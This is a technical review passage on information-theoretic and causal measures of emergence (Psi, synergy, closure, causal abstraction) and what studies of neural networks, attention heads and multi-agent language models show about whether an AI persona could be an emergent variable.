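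Ordinary statistical methods can also hide synergy. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) generated random systems and measured whether each had more synergy or redundancy. Synergy increasingly dominated as the systems grew. With eight normally distributed variables, they had to generate over 1,000 systems to find one with more redundancy than synergy. They then fitted models that allow only pairwise interactions. These models matched the averages and covariances to within about 1%, but consistently underestimated the synergy. Factor analysis, which summarises many variables with a few underlying ones, lost more synergy the fewer factors it used.

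This study measured dependencies among variables at one moment, not how well the variables predict the future, and real systems may be less synergistic than random ones. But if synergy about the future is similarly common, the theorem implies that most large systems have some emergent feature, so finding one in a language model would be unremarkable. Researchers who compress the activations into a few factors before measuring synergy could miss much of it.

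### Two coins that never interact

Two coins are each independently equally likely to show heads or tails. Nobody touches them, so each keeps its face. V is whether they match. The current value of V predicts its future value perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. Neither coin alone gives any information about whether they will match, so Psi is 1 bit. Gamma is zero because knowing whether the coins match doesn't help predict which face either one will show.

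By these criteria, the match is causally emergent and causally decoupled, although the coins are independent of each other. Rosas and colleagues describe an emergent feature as having causal influence that no part mediates. But the match persists only because each coin separately stays as it is. A positive Psi therefore doesn't show that the parts interact, let alone that the feature does something they don't.

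PID researchers have argued for years about a system with the same structure. The two coins together give 2 bits about their joint future and each alone gives 1 bit, so the equations require synergy and redundancy to be equal but don't fix the amount. Williams and Beer's original formula gives 1 bit of each, which means the coins have an emergence capacity of 1 bit. Critics objected that independent sources shouldn't count as redundant here, and many later formulas give zero of each, which means the coins have no emergence capacity.

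Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to PID and report no consensus on which is best. Some of the requirements researchers have proposed are incompatible. For instance, a formula that meets a few basic requirements cannot simultaneously keep every portion non-negative with three or more sources, give the same result however the outcomes are labelled, and assign zero redundancy to independent sources like the coins.

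Psi can be calculated without choosing a formula for synergy, but a positive value guarantees emergence only under assumptions that not every formula meets. One assumption is that synergy about a summary of the future can't exceed synergy about the complete future. Formulas that give the coins zero synergy violate this, because there is still 1 bit of synergy about whether the coins match. Rosas and colleagues state their assumptions, and Sas and colleagues point out that different formulas tend to give similar results in practice. Even so, someone who prefers a formula that violates the assumptions has no reason to accept a positive Psi as proof of emergence.

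### Choosing the parts

If the analyst counts the match as one of the parts, Psi falls from 1 bit to 0 and the coins' emergence disappears, like the synergy in the two-unit system.

Mediano and colleagues defend this dependence on the choice of parts as "not a bug, but rather a feature", since the results of a theory about wholes and parts should change when the parts change. That is consistent, but the claim that a persona is emergent is then incomplete until someone specifies the parts. Coins are physically separate, which is a reason to prefer one choice of parts. The macaque result treats 64 electrodes as the parts. Each electrode picks up activity from many neurons, so finer recordings could change the result. Rosas and colleagues suggest that a system with synergy under every reasonable choice of parts might have a stronger kind of emergence, but they leave this for future work.

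### Prediction and intervention

Hoel's distinction between prediction and causation leads to a more basic objection. Comolatti and Hoel use sufficiency and necessity, which depend on what would happen if the cause were present or absent. Mutual information computed from recordings doesn't measure this.

A feature of a system can predict the system's future without affecting it if a hidden influence drives both. Suppose two units, A and B, are connected to a switch that nobody has recorded. At every step, A takes a random value. B copies A if the switch is on and takes the opposite value if it is off. The switch is equally likely to be on or off and does not change during a run. In recordings from many runs, whether the units match predicts whether they will match next, and neither unit alone does, so Psi is 1 bit. But if an experimenter forces the units to match, whether they match at the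 next step still depends only on the switch, so Psi is zero when calculated from such interventions.

Mediano and colleagues reply that the theory isn't limited to recordings, because all its quantities depend on the joint probabilities of current and future states, and an experimenter can obtain these by intervening. The results then have a causal meaning in Pearl's sense, given some standard technical conditions. They add that prediction and intervention give the same results when researchers have measured every relevant variable, a condition that excludes cases like the hidden switch. This seems a good answer to the objection in principle, but the published results for flocks and brains come from observing the systems, not intervening on them.

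An experimenter who intervenes must also choose how to weight the starting states. Rosas and colleagues' measure depends on this choice, although they criticise Hoel's equal weights for including transitions that a system may never make in practice. If the experimenter always starts B at 0 and varies only A in the "same or different" system, A alone reveals whether the units initially match, so it predicts the next match as well as the feature does. Psi then drops from 0.531 bits to 0, although the transition matrix hasn't changed.

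The input is the easiest part of a neural network to perturb. A researcher could give a language model randomly chosen prompts, record its activations and calculate Psi for a persona variable. Random assignment would ensure that differences between the groups of runs came from the prompts, but it wouldn't show that the persona variable caused what followed, because a prompt could influence the variable and the later output by separate routes. To test that, the researcher would have to change the variable inside the model while keeping the prompt fixed, and would again have to decide which of the many possible sets of activations should represent each value.

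## When can a higher level be predicted and controlled on its own terms?

We can predict and control a higher level on its own terms when, given its current state, the detail beneath it makes no difference to what it does next. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) calls such a level closed and compares it to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, but not on what the electrons in the transistors are doing. Unlike Psi, which compares a feature with each part separately, closure requires only that a macroscale predict its own future as well as the complete microscale predicts it.

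### Three kinds of closure

Write X for the microscale and Z for a macroscale computed from it. Informational closure means that

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0.

In words, if someone has recorded the macroscale up to now, also having the complete microscale record would not help them predict the macroscale's future. This is the extra term from the data-processing inequality, with the macroscale's own future as the target.

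The definition of causal closure comes from computational mechanics, which studies how much information a process must store to generate its future. An analyst groups together all histories of a process that give the same forecast. These groups, with the probabilities of moving between them, form the process's ε-machine, the smallest model that forecasts as well as the whole history. To forecast a macroscale, the analyst can group either macroscale or microscale histories. The macroscale is causally closed if both give the same groups, because every distinction that matters to its future is then visible at the macroscale.

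The microscale's ε-machine forecasts the microscale in full detail. A macroscale is computationally closed if merging states of that machine gives the macroscale's ε-machine.

### A closed grouping and an open one

This chain of four states is adapted from a counterexample in the paper:

| Current state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
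| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

States 1 and 3 can be grouped as "odd" and states 2 and 4 as "even". From any state, the chain stays in the same group with probability 0.9. Once the current group is known, knowing the exact state doesn't improve the prediction of the next group, so this grouping is closed.

We can also group states 1 and 2 as "low" and states 3 and 4 as "high". State 1 always leads to a low state and state 2 always leads to a high one. In the long run, the chain spends 45% of its time in state 1 and 5% in state 2, so a low state follows a low state with probability 0.9, and the same goes for high states. Someone recording only "low" and "high" would see exactly the same pattern as someone recording "odd" and "even". But this grouping isn't closed, because knowing the current microstate would remove all 0.469 bits per step of their remaining uncertainty.

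| Grouping | Information from the current macrostate about the next | Extra information from the microstate |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Low or high | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits |
| All four states together | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The groupings also differ in how well an experimenter can control them. Setting the chain to "odd" makes the next state odd 90% of the time, whichever odd state the experimenter uses. Setting it to "low" always makes the next state low if the experimenter uses state 1, but always makes it high if they use state 2. The grouping in the bottom row is trivially closed because it has only one group.

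### How the three are related

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If microscale detail never changes the forecast, grouping microscale histories produces the same groups as grouping macroscale histories. Conversely, if the groups are the same, both kinds of history predict equally well.

"Causal" closure is therefore a fact about prediction. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees the effects of interventions only if the analyst has recorded the whole system. In the earlier example of two units and a hidden switch, the variable "whether the units match" is perfectly closed in the recordings, but forcing the units to match has no effect on the next step.

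If each macrostate depends only on the current microstate, causal closure implies computational closure, but the reverse doesn't hold. Replacing both 0.9 and 0.1 in the chain with 0.5 gives the paper's original counterexample, in which the sequence of "low" and "high" behaves like tosses of a fair coin. Past macrostates don't help predict the next one, so the macroscale's ε-machine has a single state. Merging all the states of the microscale's ε-machine gives the same machine, so the grouping is computationally closed. It isn't causally closed, because the current microstate determines whether the next state is low or high, and the macroscale misses that one bit of information.

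A macrostate that summarises a stretch of history, such as a persona score averaged over many tokens, can also be causally closed without being computationally closed.

For many chains, informational closure is equivalent to passing Hoel's consistency check. But closure can be looser, because it allows predictions from the macroscale's history as well as its current state. Suppose a system cycles through a, b, c and d, and an analyst groups a with b and c with d. The current group doesn't show whether the system is about to leave it, but the last two groups do. This grouping is informationally closed by Rosas and colleagues' definition but would fail Hoel's check. An experimenter who sets the system to the group of a and b still can't tell whether it will stay there at the next step, so closure here helps with prediction more than control.

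Rosas and colleagues say that the closed coarse-grainings form a sublattice of all coarse-grainings, but this seems to be wrong. In the usual sense of "sublattice", it would mean that recording two closed variables together always gives a closed description. Suppose A and C are fresh coin tosses at every step, and the next B matches the next A exactly when the current C is heads. A and B are each closed, because the next value of each is a fair coin toss whatever the current microstate. But the pair isn't closed, because the current C determines whether the next A and B match.

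### Closed levels in model systems

Several standard models have closed levels with more complex behavior than coin tosses. In the Ehrenfest model of a gas, one randomly chosen molecule at a time may move between two connected chambers. The number of molecules in each chamber is a closed level because it alone determines the probabilities for the next move. Some simulations of refugees moving between camps have the same property, so researchers can simulate the number of people in each camp directly, with computing time that depends mainly on the number of camps.

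The example closest to this report's subject is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory whose neurons are either on or off. The designer computes the connections between neurons from the several patterns the network is meant to store. For each pattern, Rosas and colleagues measure the overlap, which is how closely the network's current activity resembles that pattern. Because of how the connections are computed, the input to every neuron is a weighted sum of the overlaps, so two network states with the same overlaps have the same chances of leading to any given next state. In a network with five stored patterns, the five overlaps therefore predict the future overlaps as well as the states of all the neurons do.

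These proofs rely on convenient structure. The paper also shows that the energy of a simple magnet is closed, but the proof assumes that swapping any two spins leaves the energy unchanged, which isn't generally true if each spin interacts only with its neighbours. Rosas and colleagues warn that ε-machines are hard to estimate for large systems. Nobody sets the weights of a language model from a short list of patterns, so a researcher would have to test any proposed level by experiment.

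The theory builds on *Dynamical independence* (2021), in which Barnett and Seth look for macroscopic processes that behave like dynamical systems in their own right. They measure how far a process falls short of this by its "dynamical dependence" on the microscale, and a score of zero corresponds to informational closure. Their method is designed to discover such processes in data, but according to *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024), researchers had applied it only to linear systems by then. One weakness is that pure noise also scores zero, because nothing predicts it. Rosas and colleagues identify such cases with ε-machines, because the ε-machine for pure noise has only one state.

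### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers often start with a hypothesis about how a neural network computes something. Under causal abstraction, they express the hypothesis as a high-level model and accept it if intervening on the model has the same results as making the matching intervention on the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that it adds the first two before adding the third. The researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3, and again on 4, 5 and 6. They then repeat the run on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations thought to hold the subtotal with those from the run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This is called an interchange intervention, and the share of such tests that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

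Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that even a perfect score doesn't prove the hypothesis, because the test checks only the output. In one of their examples, a system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while a wrong explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, and they still agree when a researcher replaces m in each with its own value from a run with a different x. Setting m to 6 in both separates them, because the system then gives 9 and the wrong explanation gives 7.

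Méloux and colleagues tested over 30 metrics on ten simulated systems with well-established high-level explanations. The systems included a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a MOS 6502 processor and a small transformer compiled from a known program. They also created wrong explanations for comparison. They wanted a metric's error score, after rescaling, to be at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a wrong one. Causal abstraction metrics separated the two most reliably. Metrics based on matching outputs missed many wrong explanations, and some information-theoretic metrics gave high error scores to correct ones. The metrics they describe do not include effective information, CP or Psi.

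The researchers also designed six harder tests, in which the wrong explanation fitted the system's ordinary behaviour or failed only under particular interventions. In one, a hidden backup route could turn the output on only if exactly one of two supposedly irrelevant parts was on. The researchers' own metric, the causal abstraction error, averages the mismatch between explanation and system over many random interventions, including some on parts the explanation leaves out.

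| Metric | Wrong explanations detected, out of six |
|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 2 |
| Causal abstraction error, ignoring left-out parts | 4 |
| Causal abstraction error, including left-out parts | 6 |

About 30 interventions were enough to detect the wrong explanation in most systems. More are needed when errors are rarer. In compiled transformers that ranked between 2 and 15 tokens, the number grew in proportion to input length, because the wrong explanation failed on a smaller share of longer inputs.

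This is good evidence that matching a system's behaviour isn't enough to validate an explanation. The evidence for the new metric is weaker, because its designers also chose the systems and the errors. Only two of the ten main systems had left-out parts to test, and all the high-level models were deterministic. Méloux and colleagues warn that a sufficiently contrived mapping between levels could pass. That risk would be greater in a trained language model, where nobody knows the correct explanation in advance.

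### Is closure a kind of emergence?

Hoel objects that closure, like passing the consistency check, shows only that the macroscale is a valid compression. He argues that a claim of emergence needs a measure of what the macroscale adds causally, which closure doesn't provide. In the block system, for example, if every microstate always returns to itself, the two blocks are still closed but the gain in CP is zero. Hoel also objects to dynamical dependence because it relies on mutual information.

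Rosas and colleagues would count the two blocks as a real level, though a very simple one that stores a single bit. This fits how scientists usually think about levels. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) describes the sciences as semi-autonomous levels and says that a level is well defined if it is closed. For example, someone planning supplies for refugee camps wants to forecast the number of people without tracking each one, and doesn't need to know whether the numbers have more causal power than the people.

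Hoel is right that closure can be trivial, and closure also gives no way to rank the closed levels of a system. But the objection that closure is merely compression applies equally to a gain in CP with matched weights. Closure is close to a definition of emergence if "emergence" means that a level has workable laws of its own, but it doesn't qualify as emergence if a macroscale has to add something.

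Closure is a weaker claim than "more causal information", because the macroscale only has to match the microscale at predicting the macroscale's future. It is also easier to test, because researchers don't have to compare the grouping with every alternative or decide whether to normalize for size. If the current macrostate alone is meant to predict the next one, they can refute exact closure by finding two microstates that share a macrostate but give different probabilities for the next macrostate.

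The choice of weights also matters less. The microstate adds 1 bit to "low or high" when the chain's four states are weighted equally, and 0.469 bits when they are weighted by their long-run frequencies. The figure is above zero for any weights that include all four states, while for "odd or even" it is always zero. In a real system, the figure will rarely be exactly zero, and its size will depend on the weights.

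## What have these measures found in neural networks?

Researchers have found that the scores change as a network learns. In language models, disabling the attention heads with the most synergy does more damage than disabling heads at random. Far fewer studies have tested whether a particular macro variable is emergent. The two that have, one in a 500-unit network and one in groups of ten language-model agents, give weaker evidence than the word "emergent" suggests. Neither used a persona as the macro variable.

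### Noise in the layers of small networks

*Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (Marrow, Michaud and Hoel, 2020), an early study, measured effective information (EI) between neighbouring layers. The researchers set each unit in one layer to an independent, uniformly random activation and recorded the activations in the next layer. Because activations are continuous, they divided each unit's range into bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. EI is the mutual information between the two layers under this noise, which is close to Tononi's original use of EI.

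The researchers studied two kinds of network. One sorted iris flowers into three classes from four measurements and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. The other recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. To keep the calculation manageable, they shrank the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and kept only the digits 0 to 4, which gave layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units. They trained each network three times and used ten million samples of noise to calculate EI.

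EI changed most while the network's error was falling fastest. It was roughly flat during overfitting, when the network kept improving on its training data but not on new data.

A connection between two units can have more causal influence, as measured by EI, when its weight is moderate than when it is very large. If the weight is close to zero, changing the first unit barely moves the second. If the weight is very large, nearly every setting of the first unit pushes the second to its maximum, so the second unit's output again carries little information about the first. For a sigmoid unit, whose output levels off at 0 and 1, EI peaks at a weight of *e*, or about 2.72.

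Marrow and colleagues also split EI into two parts. Sensitivity is the total information that the connections would transmit if each acted alone, and degeneracy is the amount lost because connections overlap. During training, the digit network's layers moved further apart on these two scores than the flower network's did. When the researchers added hidden layers that the digit network didn't need, the scores of those layers hardly changed. The researchers suggest that this separation between layers may help networks generalise, but a few runs on two simple tasks can't establish that.

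The method is hard to apply to larger networks. The size of EI depends on the number of bins, although for a single connection the shape of the curve does not. The number of joint states also grows very fast as units are added. With eight bins per unit, six units have 8⁶ = 262,144 joint states, while 25 units have about 4 × 10²². In the researchers' convergence tests, the estimate settled by ten million samples in layers up to six units wide, but they warn that wider layers may need many more. Direct calculation is infeasible for a layer of a language model, which has thousands of units.

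Marrow and colleagues distribute the noise evenly so that the measure doesn't depend on any one data set, because generalisation concerns data the network hasn't seen. But many of the random patterns are probably ones that no image would produce, so EI partly reflects behaviour the network never shows in use.

The study compares layers of a network rather than levels of description. The researchers didn't group any states into macrostates, so a rise in EI means that one layer has more influence on the next, not that a macroscale has more EI than the microscale.

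### Networks trained to find a grouping

Comparing levels requires a coarse-graining, which a neural network can learn from recordings of a system. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (Zhang and Liu, 2022) describes the method for doing this that was introduced earlier. An invertible network first transforms the numbers describing the microstate without losing any information. The method then discards some of the transformed numbers and keeps the rest as the macrostate. Information is lost only in this step, so the analyst controls exactly how many numbers are kept. The method also learns a law for how the macrostate changes over time.

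According to Yuan and colleagues, the training maximises the EI of the macro law divided by the number of dimensions in the macrostate. Like CP, this score adjusts for size. For example, a macrostate of two numbers with 3 bits of EI scores 1.5 bits per dimension, which is higher than the 1 bit per dimension for a macrostate of ten numbers with 10 bits.

Searching for the highest EI also doesn't penalise a macroscale for failing to be closed. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* traces this weakness to Hoel's original theory. The accuracy requirement mentioned earlier is there because of this weakness.

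This work uses a neural network to analyze another system, which can be anything that produces a time series. In principle, a researcher could use recordings of a language model's activations. This would produce a grouping that scores well, but it might not correspond to a persona or anything else people have a name for.

### Synergy between attention heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for synergy between parts of language models. The parts were attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Experts are alternative feed-forward networks that the model chooses between for each token. The models responded to 60 prompts, ranging from correcting a sentence to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. Each response was 100 tokens long, and each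 token counted as one time step.

The researchers reduced each head's output vector to its length. For every pair of heads, they measured how well the two current lengths predict the two lengths at the next step. They used integrated information decomposition (ΦID), an extension of PID that divides up the information at both times. Their synergy score is the information that the two heads carry only jointly at both times. Their redundancy score is the information that each head carries by itself at both times.

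Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues scored each head by averaging over all the pairs it belongs to. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. In all four model families, the parts in the middle layers ranked as relatively synergistic, and those near the input and output as relatively redundant. They compare this with a similar pattern that brain-scan studies have found in humans.

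The researchers also checked whether the pattern comes from the architecture or from learning by using copies of the model Pythia-1B saved at different stages of training. The pattern was absent at the start and developed gradually.

The score is a difference between two rankings, so it only measures heads relative to one another. A middle-layer head can rank high and still share more bits of redundancy than of synergy with other heads.

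The researchers then switched off heads or experts in order of synergy, which changed the next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. They also added noise to some of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic 25% of heads, less when it was in randomly chosen heads, and least when it was in the most redundant heads.

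They also trained selected heads in a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each selection:

| Training method | Comparison | Difference in accuracy (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Most synergistic half of heads against a random half | about 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Most synergistic half against most redundant half | about 5.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | All three selections | no significant difference |

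Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread among runs. A value of 5.0 means the gap is five times as large as the typical variation between runs, but the gap could still be only a few percentage points. With only five runs in each group, the figure of 1.4 has a standard error of about 0.7, so it is a rough estimate.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the two training methods gave different results because supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which any part of the network can do, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. But the training problems also differed between the two methods, which could explain some of the contrast.

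These experiments are good evidence that the synergy ranking identifies heads that matter, but weaker evidence that those heads matter because of their synergy. Most of the highly ranked heads are in the middle layers, which may be important for other reasons. The researchers compared the high-synergy heads with random heads and with the most redundant ones, which are mostly near the ends of the network. A comparison with low-synergy heads from the same layers would help to separate the two explanations.

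A high synergy score doesn't show that two attention heads affect each other. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use Williams and Beer's formula for redundancy, under which even two coins that never interact have synergy. All the heads also respond to the same text, which can produce shared patterns in their activity. The researchers acknowledge that the length of a vector misses most of its content, and that they left out the ordinary feed-forward networks, which contain a large share of a model's weights.

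The study doesn't name a macro variable. A theorem by Rosas and colleagues implies that a pair of heads with synergy about its own future has some emergent feature, if the pair is treated as the whole system. In the full model, though, a third head might carry the same information by itself, in which case the feature would not be emergent. Even if synergy remained across the whole model, the theorem wouldn't show whether the emergent feature was related to the model's persona.

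### Reinforcement learning agents

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) applied ΦID to agents that learn by trial and error. "Alignment" here means that the emergence score and the agent's reward move in the same direction, not that the agent's goals are good. The agents learned six simulated tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The parts were 64 units whose activity feeds into the choice of action. The researchers recorded 50,400 test episodes during training and didn't intervene on the units.

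Because a full decomposition of 64 units isn't feasible, Pigozzi and Levin divided the units into two groups and analysed the average activity of each. Their emergence score adds up the information about the future of one or both groups that the two averages carry only jointly. However, averaging removes any synergy among the units within a group.

To measure alignment, they compared the overall change in the emergence score during training with the direction of change that went with higher reward. A value of 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite:

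| Task | Alignment with reward |
|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.86 |
| Ant | 0.49 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 |
| Crafter | −0.95 |

The alignment was close to zero from one measurement to the next in every task. Overall alignment scores for standard measures of network activity, such as entropy and autocorrelation, did not differ significantly from those for emergence.

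The researchers also tried to predict an agent's final reward from the first fifth of its training. The emergence score predicted it better than the best single standard measure in all six tasks. Compared with all the standard measures combined, the score did worse in four tasks, equally well in one and better in one. Adding it to the combined measures improved predictions in three tasks and did not make them worse in the other three.

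The score seems to contain some useful information that the usual measures miss, at least in some tasks. Pigozzi and Levin say their results can't establish whether emergence drives learning. Like the study of attention heads, theirs has no named macro variable, because the "whole" is just the 64 units taken together.

### A named macro variable in a recurrent network

Several studies have calculated Psi for a particular macro variable, V, in reservoir computers. A reservoir is a recurrent network, so its activity feeds back into itself. Its random connections stay fixed while another layer learns to read its activity. *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2024) found a relationship in both directions between Psi and how well these networks forecast environmental changes.

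In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) built a reservoir with 500 units and trained a narrow bottleneck layer to pass on what the system needed to predict its next input. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers generated from simpler systems with three variables, most of them chaotic. The parts were the reservoir units, and V was a summary of the bottleneck's activity in three numbers, chosen to capture as much of its variation as possible. V supervenes on the parts because the bottleneck gets its activity from the reservoir.

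During training, the prediction error fell steadily, but Psi first fell and then rose. Networks that learned harder tasks ended with higher values. Rajpal and Goodman also examined the two parts of Psi separately. Error was lower when V predicted its own future well and, for a given level of self-prediction, when the individual units predicted V poorly. This held for systems the network had trained on and for new ones. Without the bottleneck, the network learned its training data but failed on new systems.

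Rajpal and Goodman added controls in a follow-up, *Invariance before structure* (2026). They trained some networks on targets in scrambled order and others on targets from a different sequence. Psi fell at first, as before, but didn't recover. The later rise therefore depends on learning the real temporal pattern, not just on changes in the weights.

However, Psi was negative throughout training in the follow-up, even after a correction for information shared by pairs of units. A negative Psi is inconclusive, so the result doesn't establish that V is emergent. The earlier paper calls the learned representation causally emergent because Psi rose. The follow-up's interpretation is more careful and is limited to the trend.

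Over training, Psi increased by about 115 nats more with real targets than with the controls (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The three numbers in V could hardly carry that much information about their own next values, so most of the difference must come from the part of the calculation that concerns the 500 units. The difference therefore reflects how information is spread across the units more than how well V predicts itself.

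### Ten agents guessing a number

The parts can also be whole language models. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent chooses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten choices must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten reason identically, they make the same guess and the total is a multiple of ten, so they can hit most targets only by guessing differently from each other.

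Riedl compared three sets of instructions, with 200 groups for each. The first contained only the rules and some advice on strategy. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess. The macro variable was the group's error, which is its total minus the target.

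Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently than agents without them, for example by regularly guessing higher or lower than the rest. The instruction to consider others increased these differences further. Because Riedl controlled the prompts, this is good evidence that they caused the change. The change did not significantly affect how often the groups succeeded.

The evidence that the group error is emergent is harder to interpret. Psi was statistically significant in only about 3.5% of individual groups, which is less than the 5% or so expected by chance. Pooling all the groups gave a highly significant result, so the evidence is a tendency across many groups rather than clear individual cases.

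Riedl also corrects each value by subtracting the typical Psi of shuffled data. The correction is reasonable because, in short games, each agent appears to carry more information than it does, which lowers Psi. But a corrected score can be positive when Psi itself is not. The analysis records the group error as one of two values, so Psi can't exceed 1 bit. The largest corrected score is 4.88, and most of that must come from the correction.

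The results of the various tests also disagree about which instructions produce emergence. Except in the row of percentages, the figures are *p*-values, and a value below 0.05 counts as a positive result:

| Test | Rules only | Personas | Personas and considering others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Psi is above zero | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
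| Three agents together predict the next group error | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Synergy between pairs, three bins, time trends removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Synergy between pairs, three bins, compared with simulated agents | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The last two rows use the same games and number of bins. They differ only in Riedl's baseline for behaviour without synergy, and changing it reverses the result for every set of instructions. Riedl considers the comparison with simulated agents, which follow a simple search strategy, the stricter test. By that test, only the agents told to consider others complement each other in a way that shared trends and independent responses to feedback can't explain. That may be right, but the other baseline leads to the opposite conclusion.

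Riedl found similar results with Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, while groups of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl suggests that a group needs both a shared direction and different contributions.

In this experiment, personas are properties of individual agents, and the group error comes from ten agents playing together. Even if the group error is emergent, that doesn't indicate whether one agent's persona is emergent relative to the activations inside that agent's model.

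### Should claims of emergence require a synergy test?

AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for many different things, often without a formal definition, which makes their claims hard to compare or dispute. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task.

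Riedl and Rosas apply this standard to the studies of attention heads and guessing agents, and to a study in which people answered questions with help from an AI system. The people improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone. Riedl and Rosas define synergy quite broadly, so they count this improvement even if the AI only prompted a person to remember something, because the answer appeared only when the two worked together.

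Their three tests are emergence capacity, Psi and the unique information criterion, which is their name for the 2020 definition of an emergent feature. They consider this criterion the most rigorous test of a feature, but it requires the full statistics of the microscale. The attention-head study measures synergy between pairs, as emergence capacity does, so it can't support a claim about a particular feature. A study claiming that a persona is emergent would need to show that the persona meets the unique information criterion or has a positive Psi.

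Riedl and Rosas add that researchers can also use Psi as a training objective, so that a network learns the macro variable. This is the counterpart of searching for the grouping with the highest EI, and in both cases researchers still have to work out what the resulting variable means.

In their reporting guidelines, Riedl and Rosas say researchers should justify their choice of parts, target, time interval and redundancy formula, try alternatives, and state whether they observed the system or intervened on it. They also warn that when the parts' separate contributions to Psi are close to zero, a positive Psi may reflect the macro variable rather than synergy. The laboratory clock described earlier is an extreme case.

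Their summary of the attention-head study is less cautious than these guidelines. They call the synergistic heads "causally necessary for capabilities that demand integration". The ablations show that removing those heads does more harm than removing others, but not that the harm comes from losing synergy.

Riedl and Rosas's proposal leads to testable predictions. In grokking, a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. They predict that redundancy dominates during memorisation and gives way to synergy when accuracy on unseen data jumps. A smooth change that tracked training accuracy would count against this prediction. They also predict that models trained to reason step by step will have less synergy within a single pass through the network, because these models spread the computation over many tokens.

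### Alternatives to the synergy test

Riedl and Rosas don't want to replace simpler measures that some researchers might prefer, such as ordinary mutual information, but they point out that these measures can mix up synergy and redundancy. Another option, O-information, summarises whether synergy or redundancy dominates and takes much less computation. Riedl and Rosas accept it as an estimate, but say that researchers still need the distinction between synergy and redundancy to interpret it.

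A critic could also object that attention heads, groups of agents and human–AI teams work so differently that one framework for all three is only an analogy. Riedl and Rosas reply that this is an empirical question, which depends on whether predictions from one setting hold in another.

The most important alternative is a different theory of emergence. Riedl and Rosas mention causal abstraction, Hoel's effective information, dynamical independence and Rosas's own work on closure. They argue that these approaches identify macro variables but don't distinguish synergy from other kinds of information, the distinction that matters for claiming that a whole can't be reduced to its parts.

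This reply is fair, but it limits the proposal to one meaning of emergence. In the earlier system, where unit A always keeps its value and unit B is a coin toss, describing only A raises CP from 1/2 to 1, and A is a closed level. There is no synergy, because A's current value is enough to predict its future. The system shows causal emergence under Hoel's second theory but fails the synergy test. That test suits claims that a system is more than the sum of its parts, but it is too narrow to require for every claim about emergence in AI.

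Krakauer and colleagues instead require, at minimum, a coarse-graining that shortens the description of a system while still predicting what it does. Synergy between attention heads doesn't meet this requirement by itself, because researchers can measure it without finding a shorter description. Riedl's group error does compress ten guesses into one number, but it would also have to predict the group's later behaviour well enough to replace the separate guesses, and a positive Psi doesn't guarantee that.

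## What in a language model could serve as a persona variable?

The best available candidate for a persona variable is a direction in the model's activations, because researchers can measure a value along it and change that value. But steering usually shifts the value rather than setting it to a chosen level, and it often changes other behaviour. Quite different characters can also have the same value.

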